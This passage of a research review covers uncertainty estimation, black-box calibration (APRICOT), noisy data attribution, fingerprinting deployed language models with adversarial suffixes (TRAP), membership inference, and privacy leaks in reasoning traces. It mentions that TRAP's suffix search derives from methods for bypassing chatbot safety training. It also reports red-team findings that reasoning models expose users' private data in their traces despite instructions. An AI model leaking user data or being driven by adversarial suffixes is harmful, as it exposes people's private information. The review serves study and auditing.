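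Using separate estimators worked better. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. It was the best at detecting corrupted photographs, and its scores did not correlate with annotator disagreement. They had a correlation of only 0.15 with the scores of a plain classifier, which did track disagreement. However, the comparison favored the Mahalanobis method because the researchers had tuned it on corruptions of the same severity, and its advantage disappeared on stronger ones.

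Different methods did best on other tasks. Evidential methods, which train a network to output a distribution over possible probabilities, were best at spotting wrong answers, but they classified less accurately and lost their lead when the researchers required equal accuracy. Temperature scaling, which rescales a finished model's confidence using held-out data, greatly improved calibration without making mistakes any easier to spot. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore recommend defining the task before choosing an estimator for it. This advice matters less for the common task of declining to answer the most uncertain questions, where nearly all the methods did well and few beat a plain classifier.

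The benchmark also supports the group's warning about toy data. On nine of the 13 tasks, the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 poorly predicted their ranking on ImageNet. However, both datasets involve image classification, and the ImageNet models were fully trained. The scores might separate more clearly in models trained on little data, which have more left to learn.

### The objection from conversation

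In *Position*, a paper Oh did not co-author, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unsuited to chatbots and other interactive agents. They first point out that researchers define these terms in conflicting ways. For example, suppose only two explanations of the data remain, one predicting a train with certainty and the other predicting a tram with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between the explanations, but close to zero if it means the number of explanations that remain.

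Conversation also blurs the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If someone asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country, no amount of training would settle the answer from those words alone, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask which country the person means, which makes the uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues would rather agents notice missing information, ask for it, and describe any remaining possibilities in words. They accept that the two terms remain useful for choosing training data, and that numbers are better when another program reads the output.

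The objection is a persuasive reason not to treat the two kinds of uncertainty as fixed properties of a question. But the practical need for a distinction remains, because an agent must still decide whether to ask, look something up or answer, and that decision depends on what would reduce its uncertainty. Researchers also still use the terms. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning for Robust Measure of LLM Prediction Confidence* (Chung, Song and colleagues, 2026) estimates aleatoric uncertainty in language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

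In July 2026, Oh gave an invited talk in Seoul at ICML's workshop *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems* (2026), which was about guarantees for systems that combine models, tools and subagents. The programme entry, ICML's *Seong Joon Oh invited talk* (2026), has no title or abstract, so the talk suggests an interest in agents but isn't evidence of new results. Judging by the titles on Scalable Trustworthy AI's publication list, the 2024 benchmark is still the group's latest paper mainly about estimating uncertainty.

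### Confidence from text alone

Many users have only black-box access to language models, so they can send prompts and read replies but cannot see the weights. Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) developed a method for these users, called APRICOT, in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*. The work was a collaboration between Parameter Lab, NAVER AI Lab and Oh in Tübingen.

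APRICOT collects a language model's answers to thousands of questions with known answers. It groups similar questions together and calculates the share that the model got right in each group. That share becomes the target confidence for every question in the group, so 70% correct gives a target of 0.7. A second, much smaller language model then learns to predict the target from the text of a question and its answer. The groups replace the bins in the calibration formula, because binning requires confidence scores that a black-box model may not provide.

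The researchers tested the method on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, and CoQA, a set of questions about given passages. They compared it with asking the large model to state its confidence as a percentage. Lower calibration error (ECE) and higher AUROC are better.

| Model and questions | APRICOT, ECE | APRICOT, AUROC | Stated percentage, ECE | Stated percentage, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
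| Vicuna 7B, TriviaQA | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Vicuna 7B, CoQA | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5's stated percentages were almost perfectly calibrated but worse than APRICOT at picking out wrong answers. GPT-3.5 answered 85% of the questions correctly, so percentages near 85% for every question would score well on calibration without separating right answers from wrong ones, as in the example of the classifier that always gives 90%.

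APRICOT may also rely on a shortcut. Its small model did fairly well even when it saw only the question, so it partly learns which topics are hard for the large model. Adding the answer improved the results, but a wrong answer to a normally easy question may still get a high confidence score. The method needs questions with checkable answers, and Ulmer and colleagues warn that it may fail on unfamiliar questions.

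Both large models are now several generations old, and later evidence on stated confidence is mixed. In *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), a test on Brazilian university entrance exams, more than 90% of the answers that models marked as low in uncertainty were correct, and accuracy fell steadily as stated uncertainty rose. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy on scientific questions with long answers. Exam questions may be easier for a model to judge. If so, a separate calibrator is most useful for long answers, but these are also the hardest to train it on because they are the hardest to mark as right or wrong.

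### Noise in explanations

The group has also applied uncertainty to training data attribution. If a classifier mistakes a tram for a train, for example, attribution might trace the error to a mislabelled tram in the training set. The standard definition compares the model's loss on the test image z with and without the training example zⱼ:

τ(zⱼ, z) = loss on z after training without zⱼ − loss on z after training with zⱼ

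A positive value means the example helped. But training starts from random weights and processes examples in random order, so the loss would vary somewhat between runs even if no example were removed.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether the apparent influence of a single training example could be explained by random variation in training. They trained small networks ten times with each example and ten times without it, and kept five late versions from every run. They then calculated a p-value for each pair of training and test images, which is high when random variation could easily explain the apparent influence. With random starting weights, the average p-value was 0.331 on 150 handwritten digits and 0.692 on 500 small photographs, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. When the starting weights were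 fixed and only the order of the examples varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487. The averages rose with model size, and a vision transformer had an average of 0.786 on the digits even with fixed starting weights.

The true figures may be worse, because the test's p-values are too low. The test treats every pairing of a model trained with the example and one trained without it as separate evidence, although the 2,500 pairings come from only 100 saved models.

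Retraining for every example takes too much computation, so people approximate its effect using the model's gradients. None of the approximations that Nguyen and colleagues tested matched the average effect of retraining. One, called Grad-Cos, had an average p-value of 0.003 on the digits where retraining had 0.331. An approximation can therefore give nearly the same answer every time about an influence that is mostly noise. Pairs of images with a stable influence were rare. Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attribution scores only for such pairs, but finding them takes repeated training. That is feasible for 500 photographs but not for a large language model, where the influence of any single example is also likely to be tiny.

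Later researchers have instead changed what attribution measures or how it is judged. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores sets of training examples by how much more uncertain a prediction would become without them. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes judging attribution by its usefulness for decisions about pretraining data. That avoids using noisy retraining results as the standard, but it is less useful to someone who wants to contest a single model decision. The group now proposes a pointer to a database entry, which would be easier for that person to check, provided that the model really took its answer from the entry.

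## Identifying a deployed language model from its answers

### The problem and the people behind TRAP

APRICOT estimates a model's confidence with black-box access alone. In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) asked whether the same access is enough to identify the model. In their scenario, a developer has the weights of a *reference model* and suspects that someone else's application runs it, but can only chat with the application. They call checking this suspicion *black-box identity verification*. It requires an exact match, so a retrained copy of the model does not strictly count.

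Identifying a deployed language model can be used to enforce its licence. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request permission and forbids some deceptive uses. Identification can also be used to detect leaks. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded an unidentified language model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The head of the French company Mistral then confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by a customer's employee.

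TRAP is mainly Parameter Lab's work, done with NAVER AI Lab and supported by NAVER. Oh is the last author and lists both Parameter Lab and the University of Tübingen as affiliations. According to the *Parameter Lab* entry in the start-up directory of Cyber Valley, a German research consortium, Oh advises the company and founded it with Young Hwa Park and Martin Gubri, TRAP's first author. The company builds tools for auditing large models for privacy, copyright and hallucinations. Scalable Trustworthy AI's publication list does not include TRAP, APRICOT or the two later Parameter Lab audits described below, so crediting this work mainly to the Tübingen group would be a mistake.

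### Simpler checks

Asking a deployed model its name is an unreliable way to identify it. GPT-4 Turbo answered correctly, but Mixtral-8x7B gave its name as BlenderBot 3.0, a Meta model, and OpenChat 3.5 gave its name as GPT-4. Gubri and colleagues suspect that these two models were trained on other models' answers. An operator can also instruct a model to use a false name.

Language models are bad at picking random numbers, so the numbers they pick most often might identify them. The researchers asked different models for a random string of four digits and collected 10,000 answers. Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Guanaco-13B always answered 1234, so that answer cannot tell them apart. Llama-2-13B-chat always answered 4529, but only with its default *system prompt*, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. With a system prompt asking for Shakespearean English, it answered 2341.

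A more promising check uses *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. A model should predict its own writing better than it predicts another model's, so the developer can collect text from the application and measure its perplexity under the reference model. This partly worked, but it used up to 512 tokens (words or word fragments) of output, and the best prompts differed between models. Biomedical questions worked best for identifying Llama-2-7B-chat and worst for Guanaco-7B.

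### How TRAP works

TRAP, short for "targeted random adversarial prompt", also uses a request for a random number, but adds a suffix to it. The developer chooses a number, say 314, and runs an automated search for a suffix that makes the reference model answer 314. The search changes the suffix step by step and keeps changes that make 314 more likely. It needs the reference model's weights, but not those of the suspect application. Other researchers had developed this kind of search to bypass chatbots' safety training.

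The finished suffix looks like gibberish. Other models should not respond to it the same way, so their answers should match a three-digit target only about once in a thousand tries.

Without restrictions, the search tends to find suffixes that spell out the target in digits, words, Roman numerals or another language, so any model can give the target. TRAP therefore excludes 445 digits and number-related words, including the names of months and weekdays, in six languages. When the researchers made suffixes for Llama-2-7B-chat with four-digit targets and no filter, other models gave the target in 3.82% of their answers. Excluding only digits reduced this to 1.35%, and excluding the full list reduced it to 0.13%. One suffix made with only digits excluded contained "forty", "seven" and "XIII", and Guanaco-13B consistently answered with the target, 4713.

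The filter removes cues that any model could use and leaves meaningless ones that happen to affect a particular set of weights. TRAP needs models to rely on irrelevant cues, which much of the Tübingen group's work tries to prevent.

### Results and the value of a match

Gubri and colleagues tested three reference models with about seven billion parameters each. For each model and target length, they made 100 suffixes and collected ten answers per suffix. They also tried the suffixes on the other models in a set of ten, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. The table lists first the *true positive rate*, which is the share of the reference model's valid answers that match the target, and then the *false positive rate*, which is how often other models match it.

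| Reference model | Three digits | Four digits | Five digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 99.3%, 0.83% | 95.2%, 0.20% | 76.8%, 0.001% |
| Guanaco-7B | 100%, 0.81% | 100%, 0.01% | 96.0%, 0.001% |
| Vicuna-7B | 96.0%, 0.10% | 97.0%, 0.01% | 75.5%, 0.001% |

Longer targets are harder to force, but a model is also less likely to produce them by accident. TRAP could also distinguish closely related models. When a suffix worked on the seven-billion-parameter version of a model, the 13-billion-parameter version never gave the target.

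Gubri and colleagues report the false positive rate as either the observed rate or the rate expected from random guessing, whichever is larger. The 0.001% reported for five-digit targets is the guessing rate of one in 100,000. The nine other models gave about 9,000 answers for each reference model, so the test would probably have found no accidental match even if the true rate had been five times higher. The figure for Vicuna-7B looks too low, because Claude 2.1 gave the five-digit target in 0.1% of its answers.

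Even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms if few applications use the model. Suppose 1 application in 100 runs Llama-2-7B-chat, and a developer sends one four-digit suffix to 10,000 applications. About 95 of the 100 that run the model will match, and so will about 20 of the other 9,900. An application that matches therefore has about an 83% chance (95 out of 115) of running the model. That would justify another test, but probably not a lawsuit. A match on a second suffix would raise the probability above 99.9%, if accidental matches on the two suffixes are independent.

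The result also depends on which models the other applications run. Guanaco-7B gave Llama-2-7B-chat's four-digit targets in 1.0% of its answers, possibly because one of the 100 suffixes worked on it every time. If all the other applications ran Guanaco-7B, a single match would mean only about a 49% chance that the tested application ran Llama. Repeating a suffix that works on both models would not help, so the developer would need a different one.

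A failure to match is weaker evidence than a match. TRAP worked with only some of the eight alternative system prompts the researchers tried. Detection also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At temperatures below 1, which operators usually use, the reference model gave the target answer at least 81% of the time. Detection got worse at higher temperatures, but the model's answers did too. At a temperature of 2, Llama-2-7B-chat failed to produce a valid four-digit number 35.2% of the time. Gubri and colleagues also warn that filters on incoming prompts could block the suffixes.

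### TRAP in later comparisons

Companies often change a model before deploying it. They may *fine-tune* it (train it further on their own data) or *quantise* it (store its weights less precisely to save memory). TRAP's exact-match task excludes these modified models, although a developer enforcing a licence would want to find them. Most later comparisons include them.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of ways to identify copied models, introduced LeaFBench, a benchmark with 149 model instances. It tests how well methods detect whether one model derives from another. TRAP's AUROC, here the probability that a derivative scores higher than an unrelated model, was 0.712. This was the best of the four black-box methods, but it fell to 0.619 on fine-tuned models. When the researchers set the threshold to allow 1% false positives, TRAP found only 22.7% of derivatives, the lowest share of the four. It was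 also the slowest, taking about three hours to process four models. Two methods that inspect the weights scored above 0.99, so a developer who can get the suspect model's weights has little reason to use TRAP.

TRAP did much better when the reference model had been trained to follow instructions (0.78 to 0.89) than when it had only basic pretraining (0.50 to 0.71), as expected for a method that starts by asking the model for a number. When only the model's setup changed, such as the system prompt or sampling settings, TRAP's AUROC was still only 0.70 to 0.77, so fine-tuning is probably not the only problem.

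*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports worse results for TRAP, with a true positive rate of 59.6% and a false positive rate of 50% on further-trained versions of Llama-3-8B. The false positive rate is surprising because TRAP's original rate was 0.20%. One possible explanation is that the original rate is per answer, while a test of a whole model may use many answers. At 0.20% per answer, about 350 independent answers would give an even chance of at least one accidental match.

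Their own method, LLMPrint, detected 94.4% of the same models with no false positives. It uses about 300 prompts, each of which makes the reference model slightly more likely to produce one word than another, and counts how many of these biases remain in the suspect model. Further training does less damage, probably because no single bias has to remain. However, the black-box version needs about 30,000 queries, since by default it sends each prompt 100 times.

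In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) keep TRAP's idea of a chosen answer but replace the random number with multiple-choice questions. They look for changes to a question that switch the reference model from its usual answer to an unlikely one, then count how often the suspect model makes the same switch. Across four model families, their method averaged an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.793 for TRAP.

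Other methods do not need the reference model's weights. ZeroPrint, from *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), changes a few words in a coding prompt and measures how the answer changes. The same edits should change a derivative's answers and the reference model's answers in similar ways. On LeaFBench, ZeroPrint's AUROC of 0.720 was barely better than TRAP's, but it found 36.6% of derivatives at a 1% false positive rate. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts each model's average change before comparing the individual changes, which removes effects common to all the edits. This raised the AUROC to 0.776 and the share of derivatives found to 40.3%.

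These figures do not show that any one method should replace TRAP. ZeroPrint's AUROC was about 0.72 on LeaFBench but 0.913 in Wu and colleagues' comparison, so their test seems considerably easier, and their AUROC of 0.986 might fall a good deal on LeaFBench. For a developer who has the reference weights and wants to find derivatives, LLMPrint and the multiple-choice method look better than TRAP. SetPrint is the better supported choice for someone without those weights, but its matches are too unreliable to justify an accusation. If 1 application in 100 used a derivative, a SetPrint match at the 1% false positive setting would be right only about 29% of the time.

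### Training texts and private reasoning

Parameter Lab, NAVER AI Lab and Oh have also studied *membership inference*, the task of determining whether a given text was in a model's training data. Some early results looked good because the texts known to be outside the training data were newer, so a method could do well by recognising their date. When researchers removed this shortcut cue, performance fell almost to chance.

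In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using a dataset already divided into training and test documents. They split each text into passages, combined ten measures of how predictable the model found each passage, and compared the scores with those of passages known to be outside the training data. A single passage gives a very weak signal, but averaging over many passages reduces the noise. With scientific papers and the model Pythia 6.9B, the AUROC was 0.501 for a sentence, 0.528 for a paragraph, 0.697 for a whole paper and 0.943 for a collection of 500 papers.

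A large publisher might therefore get useful evidence, but the author of a single article probably would not. Results for collections were weaker on Wikipedia (0.844) and on posts from the technology forum Hacker News (0.709). The 0.943 is also less certain than it looks, because only about 4,800 papers were outside the training data. That is enough for at most nine separate collections of 500, so the researchers used 1,000 overlapping ones. The method also needs comparable texts from outside the training data, and the probabilities the model assigns to words, which a chat window does not show.

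Later work suggests that a stronger method would not solve the problem for individual texts. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) applied one of the most powerful known methods, which involves training many comparison models, to models with up to a billion parameters. It worked better than chance, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

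The other audit concerns data that a user gives to a model acting as a personal assistant. Reasoning models write out a *reasoning trace* before they answer, and developers often assume that this text is safe because users may never see it. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models invented user profiles and asked whether to share a detail, such as the user's age, for a task such as booking a restaurant. They told the models to replace private details with placeholders while reasoning. The eight reasoning models in this comparison still wrote private data in 19% to 78% of their traces. DeepSeek-R1 complied most often, but it used placeholders in only about 5% of its traces.

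When the researchers increased the length of reasoning in three models from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the privacy score of the final answers rose by about 10 percentage points on average, but the share of reasoning traces containing private data rose by about 12. Traces can end up in the answer by accident or because an attacker tricks the model into revealing them. The private data came from the prompt, so moving facts out of the model's weights, as the group now proposes, would not prevent this kind of leak.

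Newer models still have the problem, to very different degrees. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), between 3% and 49% of complete replies revealed protected information only in the reasoning, and telling the models not to repeat personal data there made no significant difference. Olmo 3.1 32B Think exposed protected records in half of its replies, almost always in the reasoning, while the largest Gemma 4 model tested did so in 3%. *Loose Lips* (2026) found that, in conversations between AI agents, reasoning versions of Qwen models leaked more than versions without reasoning, although both four-billion-parameter versions were among the worst.
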